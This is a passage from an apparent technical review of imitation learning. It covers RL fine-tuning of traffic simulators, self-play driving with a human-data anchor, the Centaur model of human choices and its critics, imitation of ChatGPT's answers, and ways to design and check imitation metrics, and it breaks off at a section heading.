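Pei et al. and Ahmadi et al. both started from SMART, a network with about 7 million parameters. SMART chooses each road user's next half-second of movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses its next word. It learns by behavioural cloning, so its basic training doesn't measure whether its simulated traffic crashes. Both groups then used reinforcement learning, with the realism score as the reward.

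Pei and colleagues call their version SMART-R1. They first fine-tuned SMART by running it in closed loop and training it to stay near the recorded paths. Then they had it simulate scenes and rewarded each simulation by its realism score minus 0.77, roughly the average score at that point, so that simulations scoring above 0.77 became more likely and those below it less likely. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another, kept the network close to where it had started. Finally, they repeated the first kind of fine-tuning to restore anything the network had learned from the recordings and since lost.

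SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 on the 2025 leaderboard and ranked first when it was submitted. The original SMART scored 0.7814, and SMART with only closed-loop fine-tuning scored 0.7846.

Ahmadi and colleagues had to solve a different problem in RLFTSim. The realism score belongs to a group of simulated futures, so it doesn't say which of them were good. Scoring each future alone would also miss the point, since a rare but plausible future is useful mainly as part of a varied group. They therefore used a *leave-one-out* reward. For each future i, they removed it from the group, calculated the score of the rest, and set

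reward of i = average of all the leave-one-out scores − score without i

A future earns a positive reward if the group scores worse without it. Suppose the recorded car waited, and the simulated car waits in one of four futures and goes in the other three. If the score is just the share of futures that match the recording, it is 0 when the waiting future is removed and 1/3 when any one of the others is removed. Each future's reward is the average of these four scores, 0.25, minus the score without that future. The waiting future therefore earns 0.25 and the others earn −0.08 each.

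The leave-one-out reward raised the realism score from 0.7804 to 0.7830 on the 44,097 validation scenes, while scoring each future alone raised it to 0.7821. Ahmadi and colleagues also tried a reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. It reduced both about as much as the leave-one-out reward did, or more, but slightly lowered the realism score.

The leave-one-out reward also made driving safer. On a fifth of the validation scenes, the collision rate fell from 5.67% to 4.53% and the off-road rate from 15.14% to 14.71%.

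The overall gains are small, partly because there is little room for improvement. In the smaller set of scenes, the recording scored 0.829, and RLFTSim raised the simulator's score from 0.777 to 0.782, closing about 9% of the gap. The score stopped improving within one pass through the training data. Starting from a poorly trained SMART, RLFTSim raised the score from 0.751 to 0.764.

RLFTSim's test score of 0.7867 includes an assumed perfect mark for red lights, so it isn't directly comparable with SMART-R1's 0.7858. Pei and colleagues list an earlier version of RLFTSim at 0.7844.

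Some of the differences Pei and colleagues report are too small to interpret with confidence. They tested the stages of their training on 2% of the validation scenes, where reinforcement learning raised the score by 0.0006. Ahmadi and colleagues' error estimates imply a standard error of about 0.002 for a sample of that size. Comparing models on the same scenes removes some of this noise, but probably not enough to show which stage helped.

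Both papers also report the distance between the recorded path and the closest of the 32 simulated ones, which wasn't in the reward. It got slightly worse with reinforcement learning, rising from 1.302 to 1.315 metres for RLFTSim on the full validation set and from 1.398 to 1.422 for SMART-R1 in the small sample, although the finished SMART-R1 had the best value in its leaderboard comparison.

RLFTSim's average distance from the recorded path improved from 2.59 to 2.55 metres on the smaller set of scenes, while the closest path got worse. We would expect this pattern if the simulated futures had become less varied, which would fit a score that sometimes rewards favouring the likelier outcome. However, the changes are tiny, and neither group measured variety directly.

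Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a proxy and that its flaws may partly explain the lack of further progress. Neither paper tests whether the improved traffic is better at exposing faults in a self-driving car.

### Self-play with thirty minutes of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses human recordings much more sparingly. Its drivers learn mostly through *self-play*, a trial-and-error process in which copies of the same network share the road. Each copy gains 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road.

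Drivers trained this way become skilled but strange. They rush, swerve around others and squeeze through narrow gaps, because the reward doesn't mention human habits and an early arrival is worth more than a late one. To correct this, Cornelisse and colleagues add an *anchor*:

1. Train a network by behavioural cloning on a small set of human drives. Thirty minutes is 200 recordings of nine seconds each.
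2. Freeze this network.
3. Train a new network by self-play. In every situation it reaches, add a penalty for how far its action probabilities differ from the frozen network's.

The quantity to minimise is

L = L_self-play + λ · E[ KL(anchor ‖ driver) ]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ = 0.075 sets the strength of the penalty. The average E covers situations that the new driver reaches by itself, so the anchor keeps influencing it after it has left the recorded paths. Self-play ran for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one graphics card.

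With 30 minutes of data, the anchor drove poorly, reaching its destination without an accident in only 37% of trials among replayed traffic. The policy learns to drive skilfully through self-play, and the anchor makes it favour some skilful ways of driving over others.

The researchers compared these drivers with a fine-tuned SMART model trained on the full Waymo dataset. The collision and off-road figures come from trials in which one car drives among replayed human traffic.

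| Driver | Human data | Realism score | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | None | 0.680 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 3 hours | About 0.725 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuned SMART | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

SMART had the highest realism score but more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the anchored drivers. (These realism scores use nine features, so they can't be compared with the 2025 leaderboard.)

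Adding the anchor made self-play safer and more humanlike. Drivers took an average of 64 steps to finish a trial instead of 38, and their average error along the recorded route fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. The share of at-fault collisions that were severe, with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

Training the anchor on more human data, 30 hours of driving, raised its success rate from 37% to 67% of trials but didn't raise the realism score any further. This result is hard to reconcile with Cornelisse and colleagues' suspicion that the anchor's quality limits realism. The reward for arriving early may be limiting it instead.

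One limit of the comparison with SMART is that replayed humans don't react. A driver who pulls out expecting the next car to slow down, as a person might, can therefore cause a crash that wouldn't happen on a real road. The researchers count a collision as at-fault only if the other road user was ahead of the test car and the test car was moving towards it. This rule sensibly excludes most collisions in which a replayed car hits the test car from behind, but it doesn't account for whether a real person would have given way.

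The self-play drivers were also given the recorded driver's last position as their destination, which revealed part of the future they were scored on matching. SMART was given no destination. Self-play trained its drivers to avoid exactly the events that the safety tests count, while SMART learned to imitate recordings that contain some of them.

When SMART controlled every road user, 53.5% of them were counted as off-road, compared with 0.5% for self-play with the 30-minute anchor. A road user counts as off-road whenever its outline touches any road-edge line, so a car turning into a driveway could count, and the 53.5% figure doesn't mean that half of SMART's road users drove far off the road. In Cornelisse's earlier check, 16.3% of recorded human trajectories went off-road by the realism score's similar test. Still, the gap between SMART and self-play is too large for the definition to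 be an obvious explanation.

The safety advantage also nearly disappears in the hardest scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 scenes in which the car's path crossed the most other paths, such as busy junctions and merges. In these scenes, drivers with the 30-minute anchor caused collisions in 2.6% of trials, compared with 2.7% for SMART. Only drivers with the 30-hour anchor, at 2.1%, were clearly ahead on this measure, although the paper describes the anchored drivers as keeping the same lead.

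## Language models trained to match human choices or another model's answers

A language model is a neural network that estimates the probability of each possible next word in a text. If the text records a psychology experiment and the next word is a participant's answer, the model is predicting what a person will do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur to do this for 160 experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available for comparison. Critics object that Centaur often does well by continuing the pattern of a person's earlier choices, and that it behaves less like a person when it makes all the choices itself.

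### Ten million choices written out as text

The training data, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Binz and colleagues rewrote every experiment in plain English so that one model could handle them all. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between slot machines B and C. The text gives the instructions, then a line for each choice, such as one recording that the person pressed C and lost 8 points. Other experiments cover gambling, memory, planning and sorting objects into categories.

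The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with about 70 billion adjustable numbers. They kept those fixed, added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total, and adjusted the new ones to make the recorded human choices more probable. Further training like this is called *fine-tuning*. Here it is also behavioural cloning, with text instead of camera images.

The score is the average *negative log-likelihood*,

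score = −(1/n) Σ ln p(choice)

where n is the number of choices and p(choice) is the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did. Lower is better. Guessing between two options scores ln 2, or 0.69. A model that gives one option 90% scores 0.11 if the person picks it and 2.30 if they don't.

The logarithm makes this a strictly proper score, so a model can't gain by exaggerating the probability of the more likely option, as it sometimes can with Waymo's realism score. But the score is open-loop, because every prediction starts from the choices the person actually made.

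Binz and colleagues trained their model on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments from outside Psych-101. One retold a Psych-101 task about spaceships as a story about magic carpets. Another had three slot machines, a number that never occurs in Psych-101. A third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data.

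| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The *cognitive models* are formulas for particular kinds of task, with a few adjustable values such as how fast a person learns from rewards. In the first row, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models.

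Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Researchers usually fit them to each person separately, but here they had to predict people they had not been fitted to. The gap with three slot machines is large in large part because the cognitive model barely beat guessing, which scores 1.10. Centaur's lead over Llama is harder to dismiss because it held in every row, so the fine-tuning taught the model something that carried over to new tasks.

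### When Centaur makes all the choices

Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur through experiments by itself, adding its own choices to the text. They call these simulations open-loop, but engineers who work on cars and robots would call them closed-loop, because each choice changes the input for the next one.

In the *horizon task*, the experimenter dictates four choices between two slot machines, and the participant then makes either one or six free choices. With six, trying the less familiar machine early is more useful because the participant can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78. A statistical test supported the claim that the averages differ by less than 3 points, but this margin is loose because it is larger than the standard deviation of the human scores, 2.90. Centaur's preference for the less familiar machine was also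 similar to people's.

In a planning task, some people repeat choices that were rewarded, others work out where each choice leads, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same range of strategies, whereas each guppy model represented one average fish.

Namazova and colleagues also ran the horizon task, and measured how often the simulated participants chose the better machine at each free choice. People choose it more often as the game goes on, and they explore more when they have six choices than when they have one. Centaur reproduced neither pattern. This is compatible with the similar point totals, because very different sequences of choices can earn the same total. But the two groups do seem to disagree about how Centaur explores, and their published results don't show why.

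A model can predict people well and still simulate them badly, because people tend to repeat their choices. Suppose machine B pays better for 50 rounds and machine C for the next 50, and a person picks B 50 times and then C 50 times. A rule that gives a 99% chance to repeating the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first and scores about 0.06. But the rule doesn't use rewards, so if it plays the game itself, it has less than a 10% chance of changing machine within ten rounds of the payoffs swapping. Planners that extrapolated a car's past motion had the same advantage in open-loop tests.

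Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur and a version of Llama trained to follow instructions on a game with two machines. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the payout rates swapped. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting choices generated by a simple learning rule. When the models played the game themselves, Llama switched machines more like the learning rule did. In some runs Centaur never switched, and in others it went back and forth as if choosing at random. Since the target was a simulated learner, this test doesn't directly measure how far Centaur's behaviour is from people's.

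The third test did use human data. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101, people have to discover a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A specialised cognitive model also predicted the human choices better than Centaur did.

### Taking the task away

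If Centaur mainly continues patterns, it should still predict well without a description of the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that it beat cognitive models even without one. In other tasks, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models once Xie and Zhu removed the person's earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well and changed the text in three ways: they deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when only the choices remained. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly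 understand the instructions, though it always did best with the original text.

Good predictions without instructions are weak evidence of this. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) found that people also do well on a task when the instructions are irrelevant. It also found that people obey deliberately misleading instructions while language models don't. That suggests the order to answer J is a better test, but Centaur had to predict a participant whose earlier answers in the text were not all J. A person asked to guess the next line would probably disregard the order too.

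Beating the cognitive models is also easier than it sounds. In one of Liu and Ding's four tasks, which involves decisions about gardening, the cognitive model does worse than guessing (0.91 versus 0.69, where lower is better).

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed information in smaller steps and from many more experiments. They deleted the instructions, then replaced details with placeholders such as "some points" or "a shape", and finally deleted everything except the choices and a minimal list of possible answers. These are some of their scores for Centaur itself, alongside those of the cognitive models:

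| Task | Guessing | Cognitive model | Full text | No instructions | Details masked | Choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four slot machines with drifting payoffs | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Searching a grid for rewards | 3.40 | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.62 |
| Estimating a number from several cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Gardening decisions | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
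| Choosing a product from expert ratings | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The critics are right about the task with four slot machines but wrong about the one with expert ratings. Given only past choices, Centaur keeps 78% of its advantage over guessing in the slot machine task and still beats a cognitive model that is also given the rewards. In the other task, it does worse than guessing when the expert ratings are removed. Both results make sense because people often return to the same slot machine, while knowing which product they preferred last time is little help in predicting their choice between two new ones.

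Oh and Gobet trained eight smaller models on Psych-101 and measured, across 27 experiments, how much of their advantage over guessing remained when parts of the text were removed or masked. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of the advantage on average. When the details were masked as well, they did worse than guessing. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither past choices nor the layout of the text is enough to produce this advantage.

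They also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the model's predictions when people had to pick the odd one out of three objects, a task where order carries no information. It did change them in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer. A model that treated every experiment as a sequence to continue would probably have changed its predictions in the odd-one-out task too.

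One weakness of the masking experiment is that the models had never trained on masked text. In one planning task, Centaur scored 1.23 when given only the choices, far worse than the 0.69 for guessing. Missing information alone shouldn't cause this, since a model without information can give both options 50%. Centaur instead gave high probability to wrong answers, presumably because the text was unlike anything in its training. Oh and Gobet's results therefore show that the models use the details, but not how well a model trained only on choices could do.

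In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) trained models on choices alone, using simulated participants with a known decision rule. In one version, participants picked whichever of four options their past rewards favoured, apart from some random choices. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.392 when it had the rewards and 0.475 when it trained without them, compared with 1.386 for guessing (lower is better). Without the rewards, it kept about 92% of its advantage over guessing, even though rewards drove the participants' choices. Participants tended to stay with options that gave them good rewards, so their past choices carried much of the same information.

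Xie then gave the model that had trained with rewards a different participant's rewards and left the choices unchanged. The score worsened by 2.067 for the participants' true rule but by only 0.194 for the language model. A psychologist who saw that small change might wrongly conclude that the participants cared little about rewards. The result also suggests why a model that predicts participants well can simulate them poorly. If it underreacts to rewards when it predicts from a real person's choices, it will probably underreact when it makes the choices itself, much as Centaur did after the slot machines swapped.

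### Memory, reaction times and explanation

Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, so simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways. The University of Bristol reports in *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* that their tests found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, but it gives no figures for either.

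This could happen with memory. A language model can use every earlier word of a text exactly, while a person forgets. Psych-101 includes tests in which people repeat lists of digits, so training can teach Centaur how often people make mistakes on lists of the usual length. But the dataset has no human responses to far longer lists, so the score does not penalise Centaur for recalling those perfectly.

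The two sides measured different things when they tested reaction times. Binz and colleagues calculated how uncertain Centaur was before each choice and fitted a statistical model to predict reaction times from this uncertainty, since people tend to be slower when a choice is less predictable. The predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly 4 million reaction times (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models. Centaur's uncertainty can therefore help predict how long people take, even if Centaur itself can't imitate their reaction times.

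Bowers and colleagues would not be satisfied even if Centaur passed their tests, because they think psychology aims to explain behaviour and that successful prediction isn't explanation. Binz and colleagues accept success on many varied tests as progress towards a theory of the mind, and add that Centaur's internal activity predicts people's brain scans better than Llama's does. But they also describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step, so neither side claims that Centaur is already a theory.

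One use of Centaur, finding what a simpler model misses, requires only good predictions. Binz and colleagues wanted a readable rule for how people choose between products with expert ratings. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the positive ratings and break ties by following the best expert. This rule scored 181.7 on a standard measure of fit where lower is better, and Centaur scored 72.5. The choices that Centaur predicted but the rule missed showed the researchers that people sometimes followed the best expert even against the majority. A weighted mix of the two strategies then scored 71.7. This is also the task in which Centaur failed completely without the ratings, so its predictions were almost certainly based on the same information that people had.

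Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, but only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. On 18 new experiments, only three of their 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without that fine-tuning.

Centaur's developers have said little publicly about Liu and Ding's study. They had not responded to Live Science's questions about it when the outlet published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Ding told the outlet that the study wasn't meant to deny Centaur's value. When the original paper came out, Binz said that Centaur needed outside validation (Whalen, *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*). The team made the model freely available for that purpose.

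Zhu, who co-wrote the shortcut critique, later worked with Binz, Akata and colleagues on *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). The study used Psych-201, a dataset 3.5 times the size of Psych-101, and found that the extra training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant makes it match human behaviour less well.

### Copying ChatGPT's answers

A language model can also imitate another language model. After ChatGPT appeared, developers of open models collected its answers and fine-tuned their own models to imitate them. This was far cheaper than paying people to write examples, and the results looked impressive.

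*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) tested models trained on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's style and became better at following instructions, but fell well short of it in factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble noticing this gap. Like the students who judged simulated crowds, they could judge only what was visible, and factual errors are hard to see in fluent text.

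The usual training score has a similar weakness, because it averages over all the words of an answer. Suppose one word of a 100-word answer is a date. An imitator gives the correct date a probability of 1% and each of the other 99 words 50%, for an average score of about 0.73, where lower is better. Learning the date, which raises its probability to 90%, would improve the score to 0.69. A slight gain in style that raises the other words to 55% and leaves the date at 1% would improve it more, to 0.64.

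Fine-tuning on answers can also teach a model to state facts that it cannot work out. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would do better to improve the *base model* (the model before fine-tuning), for example by making it larger or training it on better data.

### Copying the work as well as the answer

Imitation has since transferred more than style. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models trained on worked solutions from its reasoning model R1, and this training made them much better at competition mathematics. In the software-repair experiment by Li, Qiang and colleagues, a small model trained on a larger one's recorded work solved more tasks when the larger model also corrected it along the way. Better style alone can't explain that gain, because a task counts as solved only if the repair works.

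Differences in training data probably explain much of the contrast with 2023. If an example states only that 17 × 24 = 408, an imitator can do little except memorise the answer. If the example also shows that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68 and that these add up to 408, most of its words describe a method that also works for other numbers, so the word-by-word score rewards learning the method. Recordings of software repair have a similar advantage because they show the steps that led to the final program.

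Researchers can detect a model that has learned only the style of the answers it imitates by using a program to check its mathematical answers or run the software it has repaired, because confident prose doesn't affect the result. They can also use such programs to discard faulty examples before training, which is much harder to do with open-ended conversation.

Oh and Gobet's experiments show that the base model still limits how well a fine-tuned model imitates people. Before fine-tuning, making one family of models ten times larger improved the score by 0.062 on Psych-101 and by 0.118 on the new experiments. After fine-tuning, the advantage of size shrank to 0.014 on Psych-101 but was still 0.104 on the new experiments. Fine-tuning let small models almost catch up with larger ones on the experiments covered by the training data, but did little to close the gap on others.

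Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the recorded choices don't involve. After training on human choices, six of Oh and Gobet's eight main models became significantly worse at school mathematics problems. The smallest model's score fell by 25 percentage points.

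## How to design and check a measure of imitation

People discovered most of the failures described so far only after training an imitator and looking at what it did. An engineer can find many of them earlier by testing the score before optimising anything. The first step is to decide what to measure, and the last is to try the score on imitators whose quality is already known.

### Summaries that lose nothing

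A *sufficient statistic* is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about a model's unknown parameters. Suppose an animal chooses its speed independently at each step and goes fast with probability p. Every six-step sequence with three fast steps has probability p³(1 − p)³. The order of the steps carries no information about p, so the speed histogram is sufficient.

Now suppose the animal starts at either speed with equal probability, and at each later step keeps its current speed with probability q. If k of the five later steps are unchanged, the sequence has probability

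½ · qᵏ · (1 − q)⁵⁻ᵏ

The sufficient statistic is now k, the number of unchanged steps, and the histogram isn't enough to determine it. For slow-slow-slow-fast-fast-fast, k is 4 and the best estimate of q, the probability that a step is unchanged, is 0.8. For slow-fast-slow-fast-slow-fast, both are 0. The two sequences have the same histogram, but adding the share of unchanged steps to a histogram score separates them.

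The new score is still the same for the first sequence and its reverse, fast-fast-fast-slow-slow-slow, even though one animal bolts and the other slows down. Adding the starting speed to the score would separate these two, but not all longer sequences. For example, slow-fast-fast-fast-fast-slow-slow-slow and slow-slow-slow-fast-fast-fast-fast-slow match on all three statistics, although the first animal bolts two steps earlier.

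Whether the timing of an animal's bolt matters depends on the model of its behaviour. If the animal keeps its speed with a fixed probability at each step, the moment it bolts is chance, and an imitator needn't copy it. If it bolted because a predator appeared at the fourth step, the timing matters a great deal. A statistic is sufficient only for a particular model, and nobody has the right model for most animals.

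Having a model may not help much either. *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2018) covers methods that fit models by comparing summaries of simulated and real data. It notes that the complete data are always sufficient, but that a short sufficient summary may not exist. According to *Unifying Summary Statistic Selection for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2022), no method can extract sufficient statistics from a model outside the exponential family, a group that includes coin flips and the bell curve.

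Collecting more data doesn't fix a poor summary. *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* (2011) gives simple examples in which comparing two models on insufficient statistics fails to pick the true one even with infinite data. *Considerate Approaches to Achieving Sufficiency for ABC model selection* (Barnes, Filippi and colleagues, 2011) offers a practical response, which is to keep combining statistics until the loss of information is as small as possible. For imitation, this suggests writing down a few rules the target might follow, simulating them all, and keeping the statistics that distinguish them.

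### Kernel distances

Another option is to compare whole distributions. A *kernel* k(x, y) is a function that measures how similar two observations are. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the target's distribution P and the imitator's distribution Q is given by

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. As *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison* (2023) explains, this compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity across the two.

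The drivers avoid a boulder by steering 10 degrees left or right equally often, and the controller steers straight into it, so both have an average steering angle of zero. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = xy, MMD² is the squared difference between these averages, which is also zero. With the Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2σ²) and a width σ of 10 degrees, the average similarity is 0.57 among drivers, 1 for the controller with itself, and 0.61 between the drivers and the controller. MMD² is therefore about 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, while a perfect copy of the drivers gets exactly 0.

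The Gaussian kernel is *characteristic*, meaning that MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) gives the linear kernel as an example of one that is not characteristic. Even with a characteristic kernel, the MMD between different distributions can be too small to detect. With σ set to 100 degrees, the controller that hits the boulder has an MMD² of only 0.00007, which would be indistinguishable from noise in any ordinary sample.

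MMD also depends on what counts as one observation. If each observation is a single speed, MMD ignores the order of events, just as a histogram does. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) applies MMD to whole curves, so a complete record of speed over time can be one observation. However, a half-hour trial then yields one observation instead of thousands.

### Moment matching

Neither approach tells an engineer how much a remaining mismatch matters. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, give an answer for tasks with a reward that the engineer doesn't know. Let J be the expected total reward over T steps. If the unknown reward belongs to a class F of test functions, then

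J(target) − J(imitator) ≤ max over f in F of ( E_target[Σ f(s, a)] − E_imitator[Σ f(s, a)] )

where each sum runs over the situations s and actions a of one trajectory. The expected values of these functions are called *moments*. The imitator can't fall further behind the target than the worst mismatch over all the tests, so nobody has to know which test is the real reward. A discriminator does a similar job when it searches for the difference that best gives the imitator away.

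Swamy and colleagues sort imitation methods by what they match, and derive a bound for each group. Leaving out constants, with ε for the worst remaining mismatch per step:

| What the method matches | What it requires | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards along the imitator's own trajectories | A simulator or real trials | εT |
| Long-run value of actions in recorded situations, as in behavioural cloning | Recordings only | εT² |
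| Long-run value of actions in situations the imitator reaches, as in DAgger | Trials, and a target that answers questions | εHT |

H is roughly the number of steps the target needs to recover from a mistake, and corresponds to u in Ross and colleagues' bound for DAgger. When T = 100, H = 5 and ε is the same for both methods, the DAgger bound is a twentieth of the cloning bound.

The bounds assume that the true reward, or the long-run values it implies, lies within the class of tests. They also assume that the imitator could in principle represent the target's rule, and that training comes close to the best solution. The meaning of ε also differs between rows. Swamy and colleagues show that if a single slip is irrecoverable, a fixed rate κ of wrong actions can still produce a reward shortfall on the order of κT², even for methods that match rewards. Reaching a given ε then requires a lower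 error rate as the task gets longer.

Matching rewards can also require a much harder search than matching values. With three possible actions at each of ten steps, a learner matching rewards may have to choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete sequences. Matching values splits the problem into ten separate choices among three actions, or 30 options in all.

When Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through trees, the choice of tests affected whether it crashed. The target sometimes swerved left around a tree and sometimes right. A drone trained with DAgger to match the average action crashed into the first tree. A drone trained with a variant whose tests rewarded swerving in either direction got through.

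The recordings must include every variable the tests use. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) points out that if the target responds to something nobody recorded, the engineer can't compute tests that depend on it. Recordings of fish often leave out something the fish respond to.

### Combining the measurements

Most published scores still add up or multiply a handful of statistics, and the formula can change which imitator wins. The table adds a third invented imitator to the earlier pair with equal averages:

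| Imitator | Component scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Threshold of 0.75 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.95 four times, 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Fails |
| Even | 0.80 five times | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Passes |
| Strong with one near miss | 0.98 four times, 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.74 | Fails |

The minimum exposes the lopsided imitator most clearly, but it also ranks the even imitator above the strong one because of a 0.06 difference on one component. It is also awkward to optimise, because improving any component except the weakest leaves the score unchanged.

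Separate thresholds can each reflect how much real animals vary. Zebrafish groups differ more in speed than in alignment, so a threshold of 0.75 might be too strict for speed and too lenient for alignment. But a pass or fail result gives an optimiser almost no guidance. A sensible approach is to train on the geometric mean of the component scores, use thresholds to accept or reject the result, and publish every score.

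### Recovering a known controller

In *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors*, Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert (2022) evolve readable behaviour trees for a swarm of 20 simulated robots. Their fitness function is the Euclidean distance between the original swarm and the imitation on eight metrics, such as the centre of mass and the average distance to the nearest neighbour. They explicitly assume that the imitation has succeeded if these metrics are similar.

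They then tested the method on 100 randomly generated trees, each with three actions from a list of nine. They simulated each tree and tried to recover it from its swarm's movements. The method returned an exact copy of 75 trees. With longer trees, the number fell to 70 for four actions, 57 for five and 43 for six.

The mistakes are more informative than the total. The method failed to recover "random motion" in 22 of the 37 trees that contained it, and in 18 of those 22 it substituted "separation" (avoiding neighbours). Separation can look like random motion when it is combined with an action that pulls robots together. The mistakes probably come more from the metrics than from the search, because there are at most 9³ = 729 ordered trees with three actions and each run evaluated about 1,500 candidates.

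A recovery test like this is easier than imitating a real fish, because the hidden controller is built from the same nine actions as the imitators and a real fish is not. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence against a score, but a score that passes still needs further checks.

Jesus and Kuckling (2026), in *How Swarms Differ*, tried the same eight metrics on six standard behaviours. They used cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. Gathering together and spreading apart are near-opposites, yet they scored 0.86, higher than the 0.83 for two versions of flocking.

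The metrics are only part of the problem. When Jesus and Kuckling switched to a measure that counts how often the swarm is in each coarse state, the same eight metrics clearly separated flocking from gathering, and no other feature set they tried did so. They conclude that the way of comparing features affects the result at least as much as the behaviours do.

They also trained classifiers to name the behaviour from four published feature sets. No classifier got above 50% accuracy on test data, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six behaviours. Each sample covered only half a second, which may be too short to tell some behaviours apart.

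### Learning the objective from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids fixing the weight of each feature by hand. Demo-Cho, the method in *Show me what you want*, infers the weights for a swarm of 20 e-pucks from five pictures of their final positions. The features are each robot's closeness to its nearest neighbour and to coloured patches on the floor, and the objective is a weighted sum of them. The method then works like this:

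1. Start with a random controller and record the features of its final positions.
2. Find weights that separate the demonstrations from every controller so far.
3. Design a new controller that does well under those weights, using 10,000 simulations.
4. Add its features to the collection and repeat, 50 times in all.

This is a form of moment matching in which the tests are weighted sums of the chosen features, so it still depends on choosing features that matter.

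Demo-Cho was tested on four missions that had objectives from earlier work. It was not given those objectives, but in simulation it scored about as well as two methods that optimised them directly, although it used 50 times as many simulations. Two of the objectives counted robots in the target area throughout the run, while the demonstrations showed only the end of the run. All three methods did worse on real robots than in simulation.

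In one mission, the robots had to spread out while keeping off three forbidden patches, but the learned weights rewarded having a robot close to each patch. The behaviour was still satisfactory in most runs because evenly spread robots tend to end up near the patches' edges. In an arena with different patches, the same weights might well lead robots onto them.

Szpirer, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatic design of robot swarms that perform composite missions*, extend the approach to pairs of missions performed one after the other. Someone had to watch videos of the robots to discover that they stayed near the border of a white circle instead of gathering in its centre, as demonstrated. Near the border, they could perceive the walls more easily and respond quickly to the cue for the next mission, so this behaviour may be better than the one demonstrated.

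### How much the score already assumes

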